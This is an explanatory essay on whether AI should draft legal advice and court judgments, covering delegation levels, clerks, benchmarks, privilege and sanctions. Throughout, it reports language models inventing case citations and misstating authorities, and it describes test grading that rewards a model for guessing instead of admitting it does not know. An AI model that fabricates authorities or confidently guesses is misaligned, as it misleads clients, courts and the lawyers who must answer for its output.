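# Whether AI should draft legal advice and court judgments, and what must remain the responsibility of human judges

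## What legal advice and judgments are for, and which parts AI can draft

Legal advice is a lawyer's explanation of where a client stands in law and what the client could do about it. A judgment is a court's decision of a dispute, together with the reasons for it. In the last few years, some lawyers have begun to draft advice with language models, and some judges have begun to use the models to summarise cases, edit judgments and occasionally write parts of them. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. The best-known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

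Legal advice and judgments both set out facts, state the law and reach a conclusion, but they have different effects. Advice goes to one client, who may ignore it, ask another lawyer or settle for less to end the dispute. A judgment binds both sides, and the state will enforce it against a loser who refuses to comply. The loser's main recourse is to appeal to a higher court, which examines whether the first court made a mistake.

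The reasons in a judgment explain to the parties, the public and any appeal court why the case ended as it did. English case law requires reasons so that the losing party can know why they lost and consider whether to appeal (Hill, 2026, *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*). A paper on the website of the Supreme Court of Victoria (2017), in Australia, adds that reasons can guide future cases, and that having to give them could make decision-makers more careful and rational. That last benefit would depend on the decision-maker doing at least some of the work of composing the reasons.

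### The steps of a judgment

In an invented case, a tenant moves out of a flat and sues the landlord for keeping the whole £1,200 deposit, made up of £800 for a stained carpet, £250 for cleaning and £150 for a broken blind. The judge has to find the facts (who broke the blind, and how old was the carpet?), find the law (who must prove the damage, and what allowance must the landlord make for ordinary wear?) and apply the law to the facts. Then the judge chooses the remedy, here a sum and a date for payment, and writes the reasons. If the judge finds that the carpet had simply worn out, that the tenant left the flat clean, and that the tenant broke the blind, the landlord keeps £150 and returns £1,050.

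The Court of Appeal's *F, G and H (Return Home under Supervision Order)* (2026), a case about three sisters in care, restates what English law expects of a written judgment. A trial judge should find the facts, identify the crucial legal points and give enough detail to show the parties, and if need be the appeal court, the basis of the decision. The reasons need not be elaborate or deal with every argument. For cases about children, the court repeats a list of eight elements from an earlier judgment: the background, the issues, the legal tests, the key evidence, each side's core case, findings on disputed facts, an evaluation of the evidence as a whole, and the decision with an explanation of why it is better than the alternatives. The earlier judgment describes evaluation and explanation as "the engine that drives the decision".

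A language model can write fluent paragraphs under all eight heads. It can draft the first five mainly from material already in the file or the law reports. A finding on a disputed fact is harder to draw from the file, because it may depend on whom the judge believes. The Court of Appeal declined to disturb the trial judge's findings partly because he had heard the evidence over four days. Sir Robert Buckland, Lord Chancellor from 2019 to 2021 and also a part-time judge, makes a similar point with the story of Solomon, who proposed to cut a child in two and recognised the true mother by her reaction. He argues in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that intuition, emotional intelligence and common sense are part of what makes a good judge. The argument has less force where a court decides on the papers alone, because if nobody gives live evidence about the blind, the judge has the same documents as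 the tool.

### How a language model drafts, and why it invents cases

A language model learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Given a request and some documents, it builds its reply by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of everything before it. This method suits legal prose, because so much of it follows set forms, but it handles particular facts badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, whereas a rare and arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, follows none, and the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. The form of a case citation (two names, a year, a court, a number) is highly regular, but which names belong with which number, and with which point of law, is close to arbitrary. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted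 citation to a case that never existed. This is a fabricated authority, commonly called a hallucination, which means a case, quotation or citation that a language model invented or garbled and presented as real. Lawfare describes a database of more than 1,800 legal decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or established examples.

Developers have also rewarded guessing. Most tests grade a model on its share of right answers, so it can gain points by guessing but not by admitting that it doesn't know. OpenAI compares two of its small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, yet it scored slightly lower on the share of right answers, with 22% against 24%. SimpleQA does not test legal work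 and both models are now old, so these results illustrate how grading can reward guessing but are of little use for estimating current error rates in court papers.

Legal research products use retrieval to make invented cases less likely. The software searches a database of real statutes and cases, then passes what it finds to the model along with the question, and the model writes from those passages. The California appellate lawyer Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes one such product, Westlaw Advantage, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models and returns within minutes a research memo with arguments and cases for both sides. Public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales.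 Retrieval also makes invented cases easier to catch, since the reader can open the source. However, the search can still miss the leading case, and the model can report it incorrectly. Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw, lists missed authorities as a type of error separate from fabricated ones in *The Judge's Guide to AI Adoption Without Compromising Authority*.

### Levels of delegation

How much of the deposit claim could a judge hand over? There are seven levels of delegation, and the tool's share grows with each.

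| Level | What the tool receives | What it returns | What is left for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative help | The claim form, the defence and the court diary | A hearing date, letters to both parties and an index of the file | The whole case |
| Editing | The judge's own draft judgment | The same text, shorter and cleaner | Checking that no change alters the meaning |
| Summarising | The tenancy agreement, inventories, photographs, emails and statements | A two-page summary with a timeline | Reading the documents and deciding whom to believe |
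| Research | A question: who must prove that the tenant caused the damage? | A list of statutes and cases, with a note on each | Opening the sources and settling which rule governs |
| Drafting reasons for an outcome the judge has chosen | The judge's findings and result: £150 to the landlord, £1,050 to the tenant | Paragraphs that explain this result | Making sure that the paragraphs give the judge's actual grounds |
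| Proposing the outcome | The whole file and access to the law | A complete draft judgment that awards the tenant £1,050 | Accepting, changing or rejecting it |
| Deciding the case | The whole file and access to the law | An order that binds both parties | Nothing, unless someone appeals |

Work at the lower levels can still do harm. Buckland notes that even allocating cases, an administrative job, can indirectly influence an outcome, because it determines which judge hears each case. An edit that changes "the tenant probably broke the blind" to "the tenant broke the blind" hides a doubt from any appeal court. A summary must leave things out, and if it omits the email in which the landlord called the carpet due for replacement, the £800 may go to the other party. The English guidance therefore tells judges always to read the underlying documents.

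The largest step on the scale is from drafting reasons for a chosen outcome to proposing the outcome. The difference is whether the judge had chosen the outcome before the draft arrived. Both could produce the same judgment, word for word, so neither the tenant nor an appeal court could tell from the text which had happened. *The Order of Work*, a scheme by the American judge Schlegel for using these tools in chambers, draws the line here and allows drafting help only after the judge has set the direction. Where the tool proposes the outcome, the only safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the output before it takes effect and can change or reject it.

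Other writers divide the scale into fewer levels. Buckland separates administrative tools, aids to a judge's decision and fully automated judging, and *AI Jurisprudence* distinguishes AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges. The National Center for State Courts, an American body that advises state courts, sorts uses by risk instead. In its table, which the R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reproduces, drafting emails is minimal risk, legal research and drafting opinions are moderate, sentencing recommendations are high, and automated decisions about prison, family relations or health are unacceptable. Risk to the person matters, since a prison term is more serious than a lost deposit. But the table puts all drafting of opinions in one tier, whether the judge has already settled on £1,050 or is waiting for the AI to supply the figure.

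### The law clerk comparison

Judges had help with drafting long before computers. Ehrlich traces the American practice to Justice Horace Gray of the US Supreme Court, who hired a recent Harvard graduate as the first law clerk and paid the salary himself. Congress began to fund such posts in 1886. Ehrlich says the job grew from stenographer to researcher to drafter, but according to Marquette Law School (2015), Gray's clerks already debated the issues with him and prepared first drafts of opinions.

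Clerks now routinely draft opinions in the federal courts. Lat's *How Should a Judge Be* (2016) reports on Mitu Gulati and Richard Posner's interviews with 75 federal appeal judges, who typically had a clerk draft the opinion on their guidance and then edited it. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites a study estimating that as many as 95% of federal judges delegate drafting. Posner, then a judge, wrote his own opinions and criticised colleagues who did not. Re's *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) calls the usual product a "ratified rationalization", a justification that someone else wrote and the judge officially endorsed.

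So a judgment can still be the judge's own when someone else wrote the first draft. Ehrlich goes further and argues that AI is the next kind of clerk. A California appeal court in Riverside sends the parties a tentative opinion before they argue the case, and Ehrlich has heard its judges discuss "what the tentative says" as though none of them had written it. He infers that a research attorney wrote most or all of it. He reasons that if the court is comfortable judging a text it did not write, using an AI draft would be a small change.

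A language model differs from a law clerk in three important ways. John Kester, in a 1995 passage that Molloy quotes, wanted a clerk to be "an assistant in a decisional process that is truly the judge's". A judge can ask the clerk why the draft leaves out the cleaning invoice, and the clerk can remember. A language model asked the same question generates new text, which may not report what actually produced the draft. Clerks also have duties of their own. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2017) has a chapter on conduct, ethics and confidentiality, and a clerk who breaks such rules risks losing a job and a career. Finally, a clerk works under one judge, learns how that judge thinks, and makes mistakes in one set of chambers, while a single model may serve thousands of judges and repeat the same mistake for all of them.

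In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel describes a case where a research tool missed an issue that his law clerk caught. He gave the unnamed tool, which had access to real case law, a new application and detailed staged instructions for a neutral memo. The memo was careful and had no obvious fabrications. His clerk then said she thought the matter was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained for the court to decide, and she was right. This is one anecdote, and Schlegel concedes that he could instruct the tool to check for mootness, but he replies that the clerk needed no such instruction.

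The arrival of clerks also changed judging. Ehrlich says the profession adapted without crisis, which may be true, but Re points out that Supreme Court justices with clerks and laptops have tended to produce opinions that are longer, more similar to one another and contain more citations. The precedent of using clerks is also largely American. The district judge who would hear the deposit claim in an English county court usually has no assistant to draft anything, so a language model there would be an addition rather than a replacement for a clerk.

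### Who writes, who decides and who answers

Arguments about clerks and machines often confuse who writes the text, who decides the case, and who is responsible for the result. These roles are already separate in ordinary legal advice. A junior lawyer or a tool may write the advice, the client decides what to do, and the lawyer who gives the advice is responsible for its quality.

A court's software can issue an order that differs from what the judge decided. In *F, G and H*, the trial judge ordered the local authority to supervise the children for two years, although the statute allows only one year at first. None of the parties noticed. The court's digital portal, as programmed, issued a second order that ended after one year, which complied with the statute but not with the judge's decision. The Court of Appeal called the status of such an order a "not uninteresting question" and left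 it open. It told the local authority to point out the discrepancy to the judge, and had no doubt that he would correct his order. The portal was conventional software, not a language model, but a court that adopts AI drafting will face the same question more often.

Answering for a text is the easiest of the three to assign. The English guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever is produced in their name, and lawyers responsible for what they put before the court. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that the US district judge Julien Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI for a flawed opinion of June 2025. He was explaining who wrote the opinion, but he still had to answer for it himself, to a senator who had written to him demanding an explanation.

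Deciding a case raises the idea of a non-delegable duty, which its holder must perform in person. The phrase has a weaker sense in negligence law, where a hospital may hire a contractor to do the work but stays liable if the contractor does it badly. The American judge Hilliard, whom Thomson Reuters quotes, includes weighing evidence, judging credibility and applying law to facts in the judge's non-delegable duty. The article's rule of thumb is that AI may help with what takes a judge's time but cannot do what takes a judge's brain. This rule clearly allows administrative help and rules out deciding the case. Research and drafting reasons take both time and brain, so the rule gives no clear answer for the levels where judges most want help.

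A judge can also be responsible for a decision without having made it, much as the hospital is responsible for its contractor. If the tool writes a judgment proposing £1,050 and the judge signs it two minutes later, the judge is responsible for it, but whether the judge decided the claim depends on what they did in those two minutes.

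## Legal advice drafted by AI, how good it is and who answers for it

Lawyers have adopted language models faster than they have grown to trust them. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports 94% adoption among 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026. Factor, a company that trains lawyers to use AI, surveyed 200 in-house and law firm professionals the same year. More than 80% of legal teams had broad access to the tools, but fewer than a third were very confident in using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026). Both companies profit from adoption, so their figures warrant some caution.

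### From instructions to signed advice

Suppose the tenant in the deposit claim asks a solicitor, before suing, whether the landlord can keep the £1,200. The solicitor first takes instructions (finds out what happened and what the tenant wants) and reads the tenancy agreement and the inventory. She then gives the facts and a question to a general chatbot or a specialist research product. Some newer tools work as agents, which search, read the results and search again, sometimes dozens of times, before writing the answer. The solicitor corrects the draft, signs it and sends it to the tenant as her own advice.

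Most of the checking happens after the AI drafts the advice and before the lawyer signs it. The quickest check is whether each case exists, which anyone can do in a free database such as CourtListener. Checking whether the case supports the point takes longer. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, imagines a client who faces a charge in Kansas and brings a promising ruling from Tennessee. The lawyer has to read what the Tennessee court decided, check whether Kansas courts follow the same rule, and compare the facts. The law may also have changed since the model was trained. In *PLawBench* (2026), a test on Chinese legal tasks, OpenAI's GPT models sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that a draft can also contain arguments that subtly hurt the client, which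 no citation checker will flag.

Lawyers seem to care more about how easily they can check a draft than about how accurate it is. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a September 2025 contract-drafting study in which researchers surveyed 72 lawyers who used AI for legal work. Only 6% required complete accuracy, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. Asked what would make them use the tools more, 35% put easier verification first and 21% chose better accuracy. That order makes sense, because a lawyer who doesn't know which tenth of a draft is wrong has to check all of it.

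### Trials with law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them and graded the work blind. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

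Newer tools improved quality as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and Vincent AI, a retrieval product from the company vLex. The 127 students came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The six tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint, the document that opens an American lawsuit.

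LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives figures from an early version of the study. On four of the six tasks, quality rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent. On five tasks, the students took 12% to 28% less time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% less with Vincent. The published article reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, which was the only transactional task.

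In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, AI mostly improved the clarity, organisation and professionalism of students' work, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks, but students' work with it contained 11 hallucinations, compared with 3 with Vincent. Lawyers are less likely to distrust well-written advice, so they may need to check it more carefully than a clumsy draft. The researchers disclose that two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access.

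Another Minnesota trial, from April 2026, examined the stage at which AI helps. About 100 students worked on servitudes that burden personal property, a subject the researchers chose because it was unfamiliar. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to combine five sources into a memo on the governing rule, and the other wrote the memo unaided. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the AI group's memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time. That group also did better on a later memo that everyone wrote without AI.

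For the last task, all the students used Gemini to revise that later memo. They had only 20 minutes, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author had commented on a draft of the study. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. A client who hires an experienced lawyer is paying for a strong memo, so the result suggests using the tool early, to gather and organise the law, rather than to rewrite finished advice just before a deadline.

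The form of the help matters too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlights in the original text cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and brought no improvement. A careful reader of a summary still has to find the relevant passage in the source, which a highlight already marks.

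All these trials used students, who know less law than practising lawyers and don't risk losing a client. The models tested are also out of date, so the trials probably understate how well current tools write. The trials are a better guide to how people use a draft.

### Tests of the tools on their own

LexisNexis, a vendor of legal research products, once advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a 2024 Stanford preprint. The final version of that study, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the researchers' queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An answer that cited a real case could still count as a hallucination. In one example, repeated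 in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

These results are now out of date, as they predate Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. Independent testers have since changed their methods too, first adding a comparison with human lawyers and then marking much more strictly.

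*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by the American testing company Vals AI, compared AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law supplied by law firms. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July 2025. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymised answers, with 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for sources and 10% for presentation. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at 80%, but scored 6 points lower on sources.

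The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI suspects that they lost marks for giving short answers, which a busy client might prefer. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The study therefore shows that some AI products can beat some lawyers at written research questions, but it gives no results for Westlaw or Lexis.

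A team at the same company introduced a stricter test in October 2026. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 413 US legal research questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and listed the items a correct answer had to contain, about nine per question on average. The models worked as agents that could search the web and CourtListener. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item and its citations were valid.

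| Model | Fully correct, with search tools | Fully correct, without tools | Partial credit, with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 6.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% |

A model that satisfies each of nine independent items 91% of the time will satisfy all nine on only about 43% of questions, which explains much of the gap between partial credit and full marks. But the omissions were often serious. Across all models, the answer missed an item to which the attorneys had given the highest weight on 29.5% of questions. Models did worse where authorities conflicted (20% fully correct, against 30% elsewhere) and worst in family law, at 15%. The column for models without tools shows why a lawyer should not rely on a chatbot's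 memory for research.

No lawyers took this test, so nobody knows how a good lawyer would have scored. GPT-5.4 graded it, although in a trial run its grades matched the majority view of three attorneys slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another. Developers have also released stronger models since June. For now, the results suggest that an agent's memo usually contains most of the answer, but a lawyer who sends it out unread will often send something incomplete.

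Sometimes the right reply is that no authority fits. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took passages from US judgments, blanked out what a cited case had decided and asked models to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right holding was absent and the correct choice was "none". Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and more capable ones may do better. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the wrong citations, but it makes more work for people, who have to look up the items on which the two disagree.

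### The case for letting AI draft advice

One argument for AI-drafted advice is its lower cost. In the deposit claim, three hours of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour would use up half the £1,200 in dispute, so a sensible tenant might never consult one. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $3 a question, and 95% of all runs took under an hour. According to Davies, nearly one in four US adults in a 2026 survey by Clio, a legal software company, had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. The English judicial guidance, reproduced in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, accepts that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have.

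Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in his speech *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026) that many of his fellow judges find AI has noticeably improved the written and oral submissions of people without lawyers. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 public defence professionals in the United States, who saw the most promise in using AI to sift evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in using it for courtroom work and defence strategy. Cost, confidentiality and the quality of the tools held these professionals back from using AI.

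But when AI makes drafting easier for one side, it can leave everyone else with more to read. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that in September 2026 a Florida appeal court complained of "frivolous, scattershot arguments" and warned that busy courts could be overwhelmed by AI filings. The lawyer whom the court criticised denies using AI to write court filings. AI may even raise a client's own bill. Davies sometimes receives 20 pages of AI research from a client who has one question, and charges for checking it. Vos sees clients who want a lawyer to confirm what AI has told them and expect a lower fee for it. They may not get one, because confirming an answer properly can take nearly as long as finding it.

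### The case against, and the replies

Errors are an obvious objection to AI-drafted legal advice, but human advisers make them too. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US contracts professors wrote answers to typical student questions and then compared anonymous answers in pairs. Over 2,918 comparisons, they preferred answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Google's NotebookLM to a fellow professor's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead or hinder a student, against 12% of the professors' answers. The researchers also used another model to judge additional AI systems, of which Claude Opus 4.7 ranked highest.

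These were short answers for students, with no client, no documents and nothing at stake, so the study provides little evidence about advice on a contested claim. It does weaken the assumption that a human answer is safe. For a tenant who cannot afford a solicitor, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot's advice and a friend's advice or none.

A second objection concerns facts that the client never mentions. Suppose the tenant asks only about the carpet, the cleaning and the blind. In England, a landlord who fails to protect a deposit in an approved scheme can owe the tenant up to three times its amount, here £3,600, in addition to the deposit itself. A tenant who has never heard of these schemes will not bring them up, but a housing solicitor will ask about them. In a similar example from Davies, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract. The contract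 may allow it, but a lawyer would want to know what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) identifies a worse version of the problem, in which the model bases its answer on the user's mistaken premise. For example, a tenant who writes "since I have to pay for the worn carpet" has conceded the main point.

But a chatbot can ask questions too. In April 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, told the public version of ChatGPT that a builder had broken his window and asked whether he could sue. The model explained the law and offered a more precise view if he told it how the damage happened, whether anything was in writing and whether the builder accepted responsibility. In *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Birss compared the exchange to a first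 conversation between a client and a lawyer. This weakens the objection, though a lawyer can also ask for the whole file and notice what the client has left out.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Birss focused on the third objection, that a client who confides in a chatbot may lose the protection they would have with a lawyer. Legal professional privilege entitles a client to keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret, even from a court. In the United States the nearest equivalent is attorney-client privilege, and a separate doctrine protects "work product", the material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

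An American court has applied both rules to documents produced with a chatbot. The defendant in *United States v Heppner* used the consumer version of Claude to analyse his legal position and sent the results to his lawyers. On 10 February 2026 the federal court in Manhattan ruled that neither rule protected the documents, as Whittaker reports in *AI and legal privilege*, so the defendant had to hand them to the government. CMS's *Generative AI, LLMs and AI notetakers* attributes the result partly to the terms of service, under which the user's inputs were not confidential.

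English courts would probably reach a similar result. In *Prudential* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend privilege to legal advice from accountants, so extending it to software would be difficult. Privilege also requires confidentiality. In a November 2025 case, the Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. The tribunal evidently used "open-source" to mean public, since OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's code. Birss thought there might be more to say about what happens to such data, but warned that nobody can assume it stays confidential.

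The choice of product therefore matters. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* notes that the tribunal distinguished public tools from business versions such as Microsoft Copilot 365, where a contract protects confidentiality. Birss, who was opening a debate rather than deciding a case, suggested that a lawyer who uses a secure system is in much the same position as one who consults a textbook, and that the client's privilege should survive. Even with a secure product, privilege also depends on who is using it and why. Solicitors Journal's *AI use and legal professional privilege risk* warns employers that a human resources team working out its legal strategy in a consumer tool, without an outside lawyer, may create documents that the other side can demand to see.

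These rules are hardest on people without lawyers. Birss quotes one justification for privilege, which is that it is fair to treat ignorance of the law as no excuse only if everyone can find out what the law is. Many people now find out by asking a public chatbot, and under the current approach those exchanges are not privileged.

### What the lawyer answers for

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains what lawyers are responsible for when they use generative AI to draft advice. Competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do and to verify its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Managers must set clear policies and supervise the people who use the tools. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the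 engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for writing the prompt and reviewing the draft but not for the hours the tool saved. The opinion is advisory, and the state authorities that license lawyers enforce the duties.

In England the leading case is *Ayinde*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and filed a document citing 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and listed the available sanctions, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Lawyers whose clients bring them answers from a chatbot are still responsible for checking those answers.

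Sanctions have not stopped the problem from growing. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over cases ChatGPT had invented. By October 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that cannot be caught just by checking that the authority exists. Hicks adds that most of the matters involve people representing themselves, whom no professional regulator can discipline. The database includes only what courts noticed, so part of the growth may come from judges looking harder. It also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI and got right.

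Rule-makers are responding with proposals for more explicit duties. The State Bar of California would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Demir describes both proposals, which mostly spell out what competent lawyers already had to do.

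Lawyers need time to check the answers AI gives them. In November 2026, at a hearing in an employment case in East St. Louis, Illinois, the plaintiff's lawyer used AI on his phone to answer nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions. In an order of 30 November, she wrote that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). She saw no sign that he paused to consider whether the answers were accurate or served his client (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*). She imposed no sanction, but barred lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. The lawyer told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

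Her objection to the lawyer's conduct is convincing, because a lawyer who reads answers aloud as they arrive has given up human review. The ban, which applies only in her courtroom, is harder to justify for someone with no lawyer, who may have no better source of help when the judge asks a legal question.

### Firms that deliver advice mainly by AI

Regulators can also make a firm responsible when AI does most of the work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts the letters and court documents, and the client approves each step. It does not propose case law, where the regulator saw a high risk of hallucination. Named solicitors answer for what the firm produces, and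 the firm must carry insurance.

The authority approved a firm with accountable people in it, and did not rule more generally on whether a language model can practise law. The approved service is also narrow. It handles debt claims, which follow a set pattern and involve modest sums, and it leaves out case law, a task on which the models in Drozdov and colleagues' test often fell short. The approval therefore offers little support for an AI firm that would advise on, say, a contested divorce.

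### Why responsibility is easier to place than for a judge

A client is free to ignore legal advice, unlike a judgment. The client also chooses the lawyer and can agree to AI-drafted work in return for a lower fee. A landlord and tenant in court cannot choose their judge, and neither can accept a riskier method on the other's behalf.

If careless advice costs the client money, the client can sue the lawyer for negligence, and the lawyer's insurer will usually pay. An insurer can raise the premium of a firm that does not check its drafts. Judges, by contrast, generally cannot be sued for their decisions, so that they remain independent.

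When advice becomes a court filing, the opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes in it. Advice that never becomes a filing gets no such check, since no opponent reads a will or a letter telling a tenant to give up. The check can also fail when both sides rely on the same kind of tool. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge in Mississippi removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI to argue it. The judge caught the problem there, but when the judge is the one using AI, the parties usually see the reasons only after the decision, and the loser must pay for an appeal to have anyone else examine them.

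## How judges use AI to prepare and draft decisions

Judges who use AI mostly use it for research and reading, and few report using it to draft judgments. The best evidence comes from the US federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, to which 112 replied. Of those, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most popular (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%).

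| What federal judges used AI for | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each, so the headline of a news report on the survey, *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), is misleading. A single survey also cannot show an increase. The survey did not define "making decisions", so it is unclear what the two judges who reported it let the tool do.

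The true figures could be higher or lower. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Half of the respondents said they did not use AI in their work, but 15 of those had just named a tool they used. Judges may also not know what their staff do. They reported AI research by others in their chambers (40%) more often than their own, and some did not know whether their clerks used AI. One clerk who had finished a memo asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write its own version, and ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

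### Administrative help and preparation

In an April 2026 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Birss explained that judges there have two secure AI systems. One is a version of Microsoft Copilot that every judge can use. The courts service and the Ministry of Justice developed the other in-house. Birss uses Copilot to find things in old emails and files. The courts service is also working on AI transcription of hearings.

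The judges' secure tool, Copilot, may be less capable than public ones. A part-time judge told Rozenberg, in *Judging AI*, that it was "not very adept" and found sources of law less easily than the big commercial models. The judge suspected this was because the courts had limited what it could access. A judge who needs better research may therefore be tempted to use a public tool, which the secure system is meant to prevent.

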